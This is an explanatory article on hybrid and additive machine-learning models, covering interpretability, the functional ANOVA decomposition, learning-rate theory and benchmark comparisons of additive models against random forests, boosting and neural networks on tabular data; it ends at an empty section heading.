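# Combining flexible machine-learning models with structured components: what happens to accuracy and interpretability

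## What does it mean to combine a flexible learner with a structured component?

A predictive model is a formula that uses known facts about a case, such as the size and location of a house, to predict something unknown, such as its price. Some of these formulas, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, are simple enough for people to read directly. *Flexible learners*, such as random forests and neural networks, can fit almost any relation between inputs and outcome, but they have far too many parts for anyone to follow a prediction from start to finish. A *structured component* is a part of a model whose form the analyst fixes in advance so that people can read it. *Hybrid additive modeling with partial dependence for supervised regression* (Claes, Huynh-Thu and Geurts, 2023) traces attempts to combine the two to the early 1990s, when researchers began to supplement physics-based equations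 with neural networks. The aim is to keep the flexible learner's predictive power while giving people a part of the model they can check.

### Features, outcomes and error

Much of the evidence on such models comes from tabular data, which have one row per case and one column per recorded quantity. The input columns are the *features*, written x₁, x₂, …, xₚ, and the column to predict is the *outcome*, y. Fitting or training a model means adjusting its free numbers until its predictions f(x) lie close to y on a set of rows with known outcomes. The error on those rows, the training error, makes flexible learners look more accurate than they are, because a formula with enough free numbers can fit chance patterns in one sample along with the real ones. Accuracy therefore means low *test error*, the error on rows not used in fitting. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*,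 estimated test error on small datasets by holding out a random tenth of the rows, fitting on the rest, and averaging over 100 repetitions. Five-fold cross-validation estimates it by splitting the rows into five parts and fitting the model five times, each time testing on a different part and fitting on the other four.

For numeric outcomes the usual measure is the root mean squared error, taken over the n test rows:

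RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² ]

It has the same unit as the outcome and gives large misses extra weight. Errors of 1, 1 and 7 degrees produce an RMSE of about 4.1, although the average miss is 3. R-squared removes the unit by comparing the model with a constant guess at the mean outcome ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than the constant guess has 0. The value can fall below 0 on test data.

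For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient dies in hospital, many studies use the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Having many obvious cases in the sample can inflate the AUC, as happened in an example from fertility medicine that Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) mention in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, use "AUC" for the area under the precision-recall curve, so their values are not comparable with ordinary AUCs.

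### From straight lines to forests

The linear model is the simplest one in common use:

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ

Each coefficient is the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. In logistic regression, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes, the same sum gives the logarithm of the odds, and a *link function* relates it to a probability. The weakness of both models is that each feature's contribution to the sum must follow a straight line. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the example of age in predictions of reoffending, where the risk should fall with age and then level off, a pattern that a single slope cannot represent.

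An *additive model*, or GAM (generalized additive model), swaps each coefficient for a curve:

f(x) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The curve fⱼ is the *shape function* of feature j. To make a prediction by hand, one reads the height of each curve at the feature's value and adds the heights. For a yes-or-no outcome, one then converts the total to a probability through the link. In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) fitted such a model of concrete strength to 1,030 samples with eight features. Strength was nearly linear in the amount of cement, but the curves for water and age bent in complicated ways, so the slopes of a linear model would have misled a reader about both.

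An additive model leaves out *interactions*, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, as when a drug helps younger patients more than older ones. A *pairwise additive model*, or GA2M, includes some interactions by adding surfaces fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) for pairs of features, and each surface can be drawn as a contour map. Twenty features make 190 possible pairs, so the analyst or the fitting procedure usually keeps only some of them.

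A *decision tree* is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions such as "is age above 60?", each of which splits the training rows in two. The prediction at the end of a branch is the average outcome, or the most common class, of the training rows that landed there. A small tree is easy to read. A *random forest* averages the predictions of many trees, or takes their majority vote. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the rows, with only a few randomly chosen features available at each split. In Breiman's comparison, the gain from using a forest varied by dataset. The error rate dropped from 12.4% for a single tree to 3.4% for a forest on a letter-recognition dataset, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset. *Gradient boosting* grows trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the residuals, the errors left by all the trees before it. XGBoost, a popular implementation, serves as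 the flexible benchmark in many comparisons.

A *neural network* passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, and training adjusts all the weights together. Networks dominate work on images and text, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that gradient-boosted trees still generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, so the flexible learner in a combined model may well be made of trees.

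### Three ways of combining

A *hybrid model* adds a structured component to the output of a flexible learner:

f(x) = s(x) + r(x)

Here s is the structured component and r is the *remainder*, whatever the flexible learner contributes. In the version that Claes and colleagues study, s is a known algebraic formula with a few unknown parameters, and r is a forest, a set of boosted trees or a neural network. They separate the goal of predicting y well with f from the goal of matching s to the true formula. The second goal matters to a scientist who wants to know the parameters. A test set can measure how well f predicts y but not how well s matches the true formula, because no row of the data records the value of that formula on its own.

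A combined model can predict well even when its structured component can't be reliably interpreted. Suppose the model adds a structured component s, equal to 2 × age, to a flexible component r. If s becomes 3 × age and we subtract age from r, every prediction stays the same. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) therefore defines the structured component as *identifiable* only if no such transfer between s and r leaves the model's fit unchanged. If r can itself produce a straight line in age, the structured component is not identifiable unless the analyst imposes a further rule.

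People who speak of combining flexibility with structure may mean any of three operations, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

**Restricting** the whole model to a readable form means setting r to zero. The additive models of Lou and colleagues are an example. They are fitted by a form of gradient boosting that cycles through the features and builds each small tree on only one of them, so the finished model is still a sum of one-feature curves. Readers can inspect the whole model, but it can't capture interactions between features.

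**Adding** a readable part s to a flexible part r leaves r unrestricted. In *semi-structured networks*, r is a neural network. Rügamer, for example, describes models that add a linear term in tabular features to a network whose inputs may include images. In principle, adding s doesn't limit what the model can predict, because a sufficiently flexible r can make up any difference between s and the best possible prediction. However, only part of the model is readable. For most tabular problems, Rudin, Chen and colleagues prefer a model whose full calculation a person can understand.

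A less familiar way to combine the two is to feed readable features into the final fitting step of a flexible learner. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) presents RF+, a random-forest method that rewrites each tree as a regression on its own splits, adds the original features, and refits the coefficients with a penalty on their size. One can still write the result as s + r, but a single regression sets the coefficients of both.

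*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) uses "hybrid" in another sense, for systems in which a gate sends each case either to a readable model or to a black box. It defines transparency as the share of cases sent to the readable model. Each prediction from such a system is therefore either wholly readable or wholly opaque, whereas a prediction from the sum s + r usually has both readable and opaque parts.

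### Neural networks in either role

Rügamer points out that the last layer of an ordinary neural network for numeric outcomes is itself a linear model, a weighted sum of quantities computed by the layers below. "Neural network" is therefore not a synonym for "flexible learner". The last layer's weights are of little use to a reader because each of those quantities is a complicated function of all the inputs, but a designer can build the network so that it doesn't mix the inputs this way.

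Neural additive models give each feature its own subnetwork and connect the subnetworks only at the final sum. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues gave each subnetwork either three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units or one of 1,024 units, and trained all the subnetworks jointly. After training, plotting the output of the age subnetwork over a range of ages, for example, gives the shape function for age. The plot shows exactly how the model uses age, because no other part of the model takes age as input. The researchers also shift each curve to average zero over the training rows and combine the shifts into one constant. A positive value on a curve then pushes the prediction up from the baseline, and deleting a curve does not bias the average prediction.

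Real data often contain sudden jumps, but neural additive models with ordinary units, trained in the standard way, produced curves that were too smooth. This happened even on an artificial one-feature dataset where the only task was to reproduce the training data. The solution was a unit that computes h(x) = σ(eʷ(x − b)), where σ is the unit's nonlinear function and w and b are adjustable. Because w is in an exponent, a modest change in it can make the slope very steep. On MIMIC-II, a set of intensive-care records, models with these units had much jumpier curves than models with standard units and about the same accuracy (0.829 on the paper's precision-recall measure). Two neural additive models can therefore predict equally well but show a doctor rather different curves.

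The design also depends on whether each input is meaningful on its own. A physician can interpret a curve for blood pressure, but no one can interpret a curve for the brightness of one pixel.

### What counts as interpretable

"Interpretable" is a less precise word than "accurate". It can refer to at least three separate quantities: how many parts a person must inspect, how simple each part is, and how much of the prediction the readable parts account for. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) defines three closely related measures that can be computed for any model. The first is the number of features that affect the prediction. The second is roughly the number of coefficients needed to approximate each feature's average curve with straight segments. The third is 1 − R², the share of variation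 in the model's predictions that the sum of these curves misses because it comes from interactions between features.

They then searched for models that predict white wine quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, from 11 chemical measurements. Four of the models they found show how the quantities change separately. The support vector machine is normally a flexible learner, but its settings here made it behave like a linear model.

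| Model | Average absolute error | Features used | Coefficients per curve | Share missed by the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, depth up to 8 | 0.41 | 11 | 4.2 | 0.64 |
| Boosted trees, depth up to 3 | 0.52 | 11 | 4.5 | 0.20 |
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Single decision tree | 0.59 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 |

Going from deep to shallow boosted trees made the curves a far better summary of the model, but no simpler. The single tree uses only four features, yet its curves miss as much of the model's behavior as those of the shallow boosted trees. For a hybrid model, the corresponding measure is how closely s alone tracks f, which is meaningful only if s is identifiable. Otherwise, moving terms from r to s could raise it without changing any prediction.

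Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that pairwise additive models are not always simple enough to read, although they are usually considered readable because every part can be plotted. On data about Titanic passengers, a standard method produced curves for age and fare so irregular that Koike doubts a practitioner could see a trend in them. Koike's alternative allows only surfaces with a single hill or dip. The Titanic model uses three of these surfaces, one of which peaks for women in first class. Adding more surfaces generally improved accuracy but left more to inspect.

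Researchers have long disagreed about whether a model that is readable in any of these senses must be less accurate. Breiman held that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Rudin replies that for most tabular problems with noisy outcomes, very sparse models do about as well as black boxes, because where many different models fit almost equally well, some are likely to be simple. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets and also found no strict trade-off. Some of the disagreement is about which models count as simple. Rudin suspects that Breiman had only linear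 models and single trees grown by rule of thumb in mind, while she also counts additive models as simple.

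## What can an additive structure not represent?

How much an additive model loses by leaving out interactions depends on how much of the true relation consists of them. Statisticians measure this with the *functional ANOVA decomposition* (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance), which writes a function as a sum of terms that involve more and more features at once:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + Σ fⱼₖₗ(xⱼ, xₖ, xₗ) + …

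Here f is the true average outcome at each x. The constant f₀ is its overall mean, the one-feature terms are the *main effects*, and all later terms are interactions. With p features there are 2ᵖ − 1 terms besides the constant. Twenty features give 1,048,575 of them, of which an additive model keeps 20 and a pairwise additive model at most 210. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) describes both models as the full sum cut off after its first few terms. In boosted trees, tree depth sets the cut-off. A tree with one split uses one feature, so a sum of such trees is an additive model, and trees of depth two add at most pairwise interactions (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024, *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*).

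### The error that no additive model can remove

The decomposition needs a rule for dividing f among its terms, because a pair term could otherwise absorb the main effects of its two features. When the features are independent, the rule is to take averages and subtract what the lower terms already explain:

f₀ = E[f(x)]

fⱼ(xⱼ) = E[f(x) | xⱼ] − f₀

fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) = E[f(x) | xⱼ, xₖ] − fⱼ(xⱼ) − fₖ(xₖ) − f₀

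E means the average over the population, and E[f(x) | xⱼ] is the average over all cases with the same value of xⱼ. An interaction is the variation left after the main effects have explained as much as they can. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) defines it the same way.

Averaging an interaction term fⱼₖ over xₖ, with xⱼ held fixed, gives zero. An interaction term is therefore uncorrelated with every function of a single feature. Different interaction terms are also uncorrelated, so the variance of f is exactly the sum of 2ᵖ − 1 separate variances, as *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) explains.

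The loss from additivity follows in one line. Write f = A + I, where A is the constant plus the main effects and I is the sum of all interactions, and let g be any additive model. Since A − g is itself a sum of one-feature functions, it is uncorrelated with I, and the squared error has no cross term:

E[(f − g)²] = E[(A − g)²] + Var(I)

The best additive model sets g = A, leaving an error of Var(I), the variance of the interactions. Neither more data nor more flexible curves can reduce this error. Noise in the outcomes adds further error that no model can remove.

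Take two independent features that each equal +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the outcome be

y = x₁ + x₂ + c·x₁x₂

The three terms have variances 1, 1 and c². The best additive model is x₁ + x₂, and its R² is 2/(2 + c²). That is 0.89 at c = 0.5, 0.67 at c = 1 and 0.33 at c = 2. The table shows all four cases at c = 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | y | Best additive prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
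| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The outcome is high only when both features are +1, so this is the logical rule AND, and an additive model explains two thirds of its variance. With c = −1, the same formula gives the rule OR, with the same R². Lengerich and colleagues use AND and OR to show that rules that look like different kinds of interaction can contain the same one, here the product x₁x₂ with opposite signs. The product alone, with its sign flipped, is the rule XOR ("one or the other but not both"). It has no main effects, so the best additive model of it is a constant, with an R² of 0.

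A product in the true formula need not mean a large interaction, though. Suppose the outcome is the area of a room whose sides vary independently around 10 feet with a standard deviation of 2. The area can be rewritten around the average room:

x₁x₂ = 100 + 10(x₁ − 10) + 10(x₂ − 10) + (x₁ − 10)(x₂ − 10)

The two main effects together have a variance of 800 and the interaction has a variance of 16, so an additive model reaches an R² of 0.98. On a logarithmic scale, an additive model would fit the area exactly, because the log of the area is the sum of the logs of the sides. The error of an additive model therefore depends on the range of the data and the link function as well as the formula.

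### Correlated features

If the two ±1 features have correlation ρ, they agree in a share (1 + ρ)/2 of cases, and the variance that an additive model can't capture falls from c² to c²(1 − ρ²). The product x₁x₂ is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ, so its average is ρ and its variance is 1 − ρ². The additive model can absorb the average into its constant but can't capture anything more, because the product is still uncorrelated with both x₁ and x₂. If the features always agree, the product is always 1, so the additive model loses nothing.

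A smaller loss in variance does not guarantee a better R², because correlation also changes the variance of x₁ + x₂. For ρ strictly between −1 and 1, the best additive R² is 2/(2 + c²(1 − ρ)). At c = 1, this is 0.67 when ρ = 0, 0.80 when ρ = 0.5, and 0.57 when ρ = −0.5, although the lost variance is 0.75 in both correlated cases.

When features are correlated in the training data, a low average error can also hide an interaction that the additive model misses. With c = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the model has a mean squared error of only 0.19. It misses by 0.1 on the 95% of cases where the features agree and by 1.9 on the 5% where they differ. If the same model were applied to a population where the features were independent, they would differ in half of the cases and the mean squared error would be 1.81. An additive model fitted to that population from the start would have a mean squared error of 1.

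Sometimes the data contain too few combinations of feature values for an interaction to exist. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) considers two yes-or-no features that are never both "yes". Only three combinations occur, and a constant and two main effects can match any three values exactly. The interaction term is therefore redundant, and we cannot learn from the data what would happen if both features were "yes".

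When features are dependent, the decomposition generally satisfies only a weaker condition called hierarchical orthogonality. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features, but it may correlate with terms in other features. With two features, the additive loss is still exactly the variance of the interaction. With three or more, it can be smaller, because a function of x₃ can capture part of an interaction between x₁ and x₂.

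### How much variation lies in interactions?

Researchers can't decompose the true function of a real dataset, because they don't know it, but they can decompose a trained model. In the work on categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues computed how much of the variation in several black boxes' predictions the main effects reproduce:

| Dataset | Trained model | R² of the main effects alone |
|---|---|---|
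| Poker hands | Transformer network | 0.003 |
| Dota 2 match results | Deep neural network | 0.36 |
| Connect-4 positions | Random forest | 0.45 |
| Handwritten digits, black-and-white pixels | Neural network | 0.54 |

Poker is close to a worst case for an additive model, because whether a hand holds a pair depends on two cards matching, and no single card shows that. By contrast, on a mushroom dataset with 22 features, the main effects reproduced the classifier's predictions almost perfectly.

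Numeric tabular data seem more like the mushroom example than the poker example. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues found that main effects and pairwise interactions reproduced at least 85% of the variation in the predictions of every model they decomposed, across six common datasets. For boosted trees trained on census data, main effects alone reached 91%. These figures probably understate the share due to main effects and pairwise interactions, because the estimated decomposition has some error. It reproduced only 94% of the variation for a neural additive model of California house prices, which has no interactions by construction. The figures also describe what the models learned, which may differ from the true relationships, and they don't measure how much accuracy additive models lose.

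### Why adding a component does not narrow the model

The loss derived above comes from restricting the whole model. A hybrid model s + r does not share it, because s can always be zero, with all its coefficients or curves flat, and the sum is then just r. Every function that the flexible learner could produce alone is still available, so

lowest possible error of s + r ≤ lowest possible error of r

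The inequality can be strict. For example, a forest with a limited number of leaves predicts in steps, so it can only approximate a sloping line, but adding a linear term lets the model produce the line exactly. If r can already produce every version of s, the two sides are equal. In that case, s adds nothing to what the model can express and is not identifiable without a further rule.

So if a hybrid model predicts worse than its flexible learner alone, the form of the model is not the cause. The problem may be in estimation, because the extra parameters in s can fit noise, or in training, because the fitting procedure may not find the best available sum. Orthogonalization, for example, only moves terms between s and r, but it can still disrupt a network's training.

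The argument assumes that r keeps its full flexibility and that s can be zero. If an analyst fits s first and then holds it fixed, r must learn f − s, which may be harder to learn than f if s is wrong. For example, if s includes a mistaken linear slope, a random forest would have to cancel it with a step function.

### The cost of assuming too little

Since a flexible learner can express additive functions along with everything else, one might ask why anyone would restrict it. The reason is that a wider choice of functions takes more data to narrow down. Suppose that f is m times differentiable, so that a larger m means a smoother function, and that nothing else is known about it. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out how fast the error can shrink as the number of rows n grows. In terms of squared error, the best rate that any method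 can guarantee for all such functions is

n^(−2m/(2m + p))

The number of features p sits in the exponent, so each extra feature slows learning down. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. If f is additive, the rate improves to

n^(−2m/(2m + 1))

which no longer depends on p. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, proved that one can estimate the curves of an additive function of many features at the same rate as a single curve. The result also covers functions that are not additive, in the sense that the estimates then approach the closest additive approximation to f at that rate. A later extension by Stone, which Bhattacharya, Fan and Mukherjee (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks for Nonparametric Interaction Models with Diverging Dimension*, set beside these two, handles interactions among at most k features and replaces the 1 in the exponent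 with k.

The table gives the rates for n = 10,000, m = 2 and p = 10.

| Assumption about f | Rate | Value at n = 10,000 | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | n^(−4/5) | 0.0006 | 2.4 times as many rows |
| At most pairwise interactions | n^(−2/3) | 0.002 | 2.8 times |
| Smooth, otherwise unrestricted | n^(−2/7) | 0.07 | 11 times |

The values in the third column leave out an unknown constant that multiplies each rate, so they are not predicted errors. This constant depends on the noise and, for additive functions, still on p. The last column is safer to compare because the constants cancel.

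The gap arises because a method with no assumptions has to learn f separately in each neighborhood. Halving the range of each of ten features makes 1,024 cells, with about ten rows in each. An additive model that halves the range of one feature has about 5,000 rows on each side to learn that feature's curve.

To compare these rates with the interaction variance from earlier, suppose for illustration that both constants equal 1 and the interactions have a variance of 0.01. The additive model's error can never fall below 0.01, but the unrestricted rate does not reach 0.01 until n is ten million. With a smaller sample, the additive model would predict better even though it is wrong. A restricted model can therefore beat a flexible one even when the restriction is false, provided the interactions are small and the data limited.

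The slow rate alone doesn't determine which model to choose, because it is what a method can guarantee for the least favorable smooth function. A flexible learner may do much better on an additive function, depending on how it learns. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite earlier proofs that suitably sized neural networks can reach nearly the k-feature rate when f contains only k-feature interactions, even if nobody specifies which features interact.

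### Why a single tree is bad at sums

Decision trees do pay. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, proved a lower bound on their error when the true function is a sum of k smooth one-feature curves. For a single tree, the expected squared error can't shrink faster than

n^(−2/(k + 2))

This is the best guaranteed rate for an arbitrary once-differentiable function of k features, so the additivity of f does not improve the tree's rate. A method designed for additive functions can achieve n^(−2/3) for a fixed number of such curves. With k = 10, halving the error takes 64 times as many rows for the tree and 2.8 times as many for the additive method.

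The proof starts from a trade-off between two errors. If the tree has L leaves and the noise has variance σ², then

expected error ≥ (average variance of f within a leaf) + L·σ²/(2n)

Adding leaves reduces the first part of the error, because f varies less within a smaller region, but increases the second, because each leaf averages fewer rows. If each leaf is a box with sides of length h, all k curves vary inside it, so the first part is proportional to h². Filling the space takes about h^(−k) boxes, so the second part is proportional to h^(−k)/n. The two parts balance when h is about n^(−1/(k + 2)), which gives an error of about n^(−2/(k + 2)).

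The bound holds even for the best possible set of leaves, chosen with full knowledge of f, so the usual criticism of trees, that they choose one split at a time without looking ahead, can't explain it. Tan and colleagues attribute it to the way a tree predicts, by averaging only the rows in one leaf. In an additive function, the effect of age is the same in every part of the data, but a tree has to estimate it separately in each leaf.

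*Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an outcome that goes up by 1 if x₁ is positive, and by another 1 if x₂ and x₃ are both positive. Adding the outputs of two trees, one with one split and one with two, can represent this function. A single tree needs at least five splits, because each branch of the x₁ split needs its own copy of the two-split tree. In general the leaf counts multiply, so a single tree would need 1,024 leaves to represent a sum of ten one-split trees.

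The theorem covers "honest" trees that split on one feature at a time. A tree is honest if one sample determines its splits and a separate sample supplies its leaf averages. Each of the k curves must have a definite slope over at least some interval, but the features need not be independent. The bound takes a different form for yes-or-no features, because a finite tree can separate every combination of them.

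### What the bound leaves open for forests

A random forest's prediction at a point uses rows from the overlapping leaves of many trees. The theorem does not cover forests, and simulations suggest that the bound does not hold for them. Tan and colleagues generated data with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 had a linear effect, and tracked the test error as n grew. The error of honest trees fell at almost exactly the rate in the bound. Ordinary trees, which use the same rows to choose splits and to estimate leaf values, improved at a similar rate. Forests improved markedly faster, but still much more slowly than the best rate for additive functions.

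No one seems to have proved how fast a standard forest learns an additive function. *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles* (Vu and Watson, 2026) shows that a close relative of Breiman's forest reaches the best possible rate for one class of functions. The proof assumes that a tree can resolve the main patterns in the target function with a number of leaves proportional to the number of patterns. Sparse additive functions, in which only a few features matter, violate that assumption, so the result doesn't establish whether forests learn additive functions quickly or slowly.

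Methods that build a sum of trees from the outset are better suited to additive functions. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) add up many small trees and average over the plausible versions of that sum. According to *Posterior Concentration for Bayesian Regression Trees and Forests* (2017), BART learns additive functions at a nearly optimal rate, and *The art of BART* (2020) notes that it does so without any adjustment for additivity. *Random Planted Forest* (Hiabu, Mammen and Meyer, 2021) replaces each tree of a forest with a family of trees whose outputs are added together, and lets the analyst cap the number of features that may interact. For additive functions, an idealized version with splits chosen independently of the data comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimal rate. In the paper's simulations, removing the cap made predictions only slightly worse even when the true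 function was additive.

A more direct remedy, suggested by Tan and colleagues, is to combine trees with linear or additive methods. The linear or additive part estimates each overall trend from all the rows, and the trees model the interactions.

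## How much accuracy do purely additive models lose in practice?

An additive model's error can't fall below the variance of the interactions, but that variance is unknown in real datasets. Researchers therefore fit additive models and flexible learners to the same data and compare their errors on new rows. The additive model's error ranges from not measurably higher than the flexible learner's to more than twice as high.

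### Benchmarks that found no strict trade-off

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) calls the comparison by Kruschel and colleagues strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The comparison uses ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and ten with numeric ones. It tests seven additive models against a linear model, a single decision tree and five black boxes: random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosting library), a standard neural network, and TabNet, a network designed for tables. Including the search for good settings, it took 68,500 model runs. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, summarize the outcome as competitive accuracy with better interpretability on six criteria: additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity and ease of plotting.

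"No strict trade-off" means only that the more readable model doesn't always predict worse. A few datasets on which an additive model is as accurate as a more flexible one are enough to show this, but additive models could still be much less accurate on the others.

*GAM(e) changer or not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same group, compared five additive models with six common alternatives on twelve datasets, using default or recommended settings. The researchers describe the scores as very close. For yes-or-no outcomes, the largest gap was 0.012 in the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. For numeric outcomes, the largest gap was 0.019 in RMSE, on bike rentals, where the best additive model scored 0.060 and XGBoost scored 0.041. The additive model's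 error was 46% higher, and the gap looks small only because the outcome is on a small scale.

These gaps are also measured from the best of the five additive models on each dataset, which makes the group as a whole look more accurate than it is. On an airline dataset, the best was ExNN. Its curves take mixtures of all the features as input, so it isn't additive in the sense used here.

Comparisons with neural networks are similarly mixed. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review of 143 papers and 430 datasets, found that neither approach was consistently more accurate. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets with more features, roughly as the learning rates in the previous section would predict. The review also notes that analysts who fit additive models with splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces)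 often leave out complex interactions because they are hard to estimate that way.

### Six datasets side by side

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) gives scores for fourteen models on six datasets, so readers can follow one family of models from additive to pairwise to unrestricted. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the current form of the boosted additive model that Lou and colleagues introduced. The neural additive model is abbreviated NAM. NBM builds all its curves from a shared set of functions, and NODE-GAM builds them from trees that train like a neural network. EB2M, NA2M, NB2M and NODE-GA2M add pairwise surfaces to these four models. NODE is the unrestricted counterpart of NODE-GAM.

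| Model | Type | Housing (RMSE) | MIMIC-II (AUC) | MIMIC-III (AUC) | Income (AUC) | Credit (AUC) | Year (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Black box | 0.501 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.914 | 0.981 | 78.48 |
| NODE | Black box | 0.523 | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.919 | 0.981 | 76.21 |
| XGBoost | Black box | 0.443 | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.928 | 0.978 | 78.53 |
| EB2M | Pairwise | 0.492 | 0.848 | 0.821 | 0.928 | 0.982 | 83.16 |
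| NA2M | Pairwise | 0.492 | 0.843 | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.985 | 79.80 |
| NB2M | Pairwise | 0.478 | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.917 | 0.978 | 79.01 |
| NODE-GA2M | Pairwise | 0.476 | 0.846 | 0.822 | 0.923 | 0.986 | 79.57 |
| Linear | Linear | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.900 | 0.976 | 88.89 |
| Spline | Additive | 0.568 | 0.825 | 0.812 | 0.918 | 0.982 | 85.96 |
| EBM | Additive | 0.559 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.927 | 0.974 | 85.81 |
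| NAM | Additive | 0.572 | 0.834 | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.977 | 85.25 |
| NBM | Additive | 0.564 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.918 | 0.981 | 85.10 |
| NODE-GAM | Additive | 0.558 | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 85.09 |
| Neural additive experts | Adjustable | 0.451 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.927 | 0.982 | 78.66 |

Lower scores are better for Housing and Year, and higher scores are better elsewhere. The last row shows the researchers' own model, which is not purely additive because each feature's contribution can depend on the other features.

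On Housing, the RMSE is 0.443 for XGBoost, 0.492 for the pairwise version of EBM and 0.559 for the additive version. Squaring these values gives 0.196, 0.242 and 0.312, which are on the same scale as the interaction variance. The pairwise surfaces therefore remove about 61% of the additive model's excess squared error over XGBoost. The other 39% could come from interactions among three or more features, or from differences in how well each method fits what it can represent. On Income, the surfaces add almost nothing, since XGBoost and the pairwise model both have an AUC of 0.928 and the additive model has 0.927.

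Black-box models also differ in accuracy. Both neural networks do worse on Housing than all four pairwise models. On MIMIC-II, an intensive-care dataset, three of the four pairwise models score slightly higher than any black box, but the table's source gives margins of about ±0.012 for these scores, so the order could easily be due to chance.

### Why the gap varies

A flexible learner can improve on a linear model by fitting nonlinear effects for single features and by letting features interact, but a purely additive model can do only the first. The table gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. The best purely additive model achieves 96% of the gain from the linear model to the best black box on Income, 81% on MIMIC-II, 75% on MIMIC-III, 67% on Housing (in squared error) and only 30% on Year. On Credit, this percentage isn't meaningful because the spline model scores slightly above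 all three black boxes.

The Income data seem to require mostly curved effects. In the spline model that Zschech and colleagues fitted to similar census data, the contribution of age turns positive at about 30, rises until about 50 and then declines for a while. Capturing this pattern takes a curve rather than a straight line. House prices in California depend on location, which the data record as latitude and longitude. Neither coordinate identifies an expensive area by itself, so adding a curve for latitude to a curve for longitude can only approximate how prices vary by location. The Year task is to predict a song's release year from measurements of its sound, and a single measurement is of little use for dating a song without the others.

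Bike rentals show a much larger loss. In tests by Koike, additive EBM had an RMSE of 99.8 rentals, pairwise EBM 49.4 and XGBoost 40.6. Adding pairwise terms therefore removed about 90% of the additive model's excess squared error over XGBoost. Koike attributes the gap to strong interactions. An obvious candidate is the interaction between hour and type of day, since commuters produce morning and evening peaks on working days, while weekend riders come out around midday. An additive model has to use one hourly curve for both. A single decision tree, with an RMSE of 58.6, also did far better than the additive models on bike rentals, but it was the least accurate model on wine quality and roughly matched the linear model on house prices.

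For some outcomes, most models perform about equally well. On Koike's diabetes data, with 70,692 people and 21 features, every model except the single tree had an AUC between 0.823 and 0.832. XGBoost was at the bottom of that range, just below logistic regression. Either the risk factors combine almost additively on the log-odds scale, or their interactions are too weak relative to the noise to improve predictions. The AUC may also hide some of the additive models' loss in accuracy, because it depends only on how a model ranks people, not on whether its predicted risks are correct.

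### Three hundred datasets and 190 surfaces

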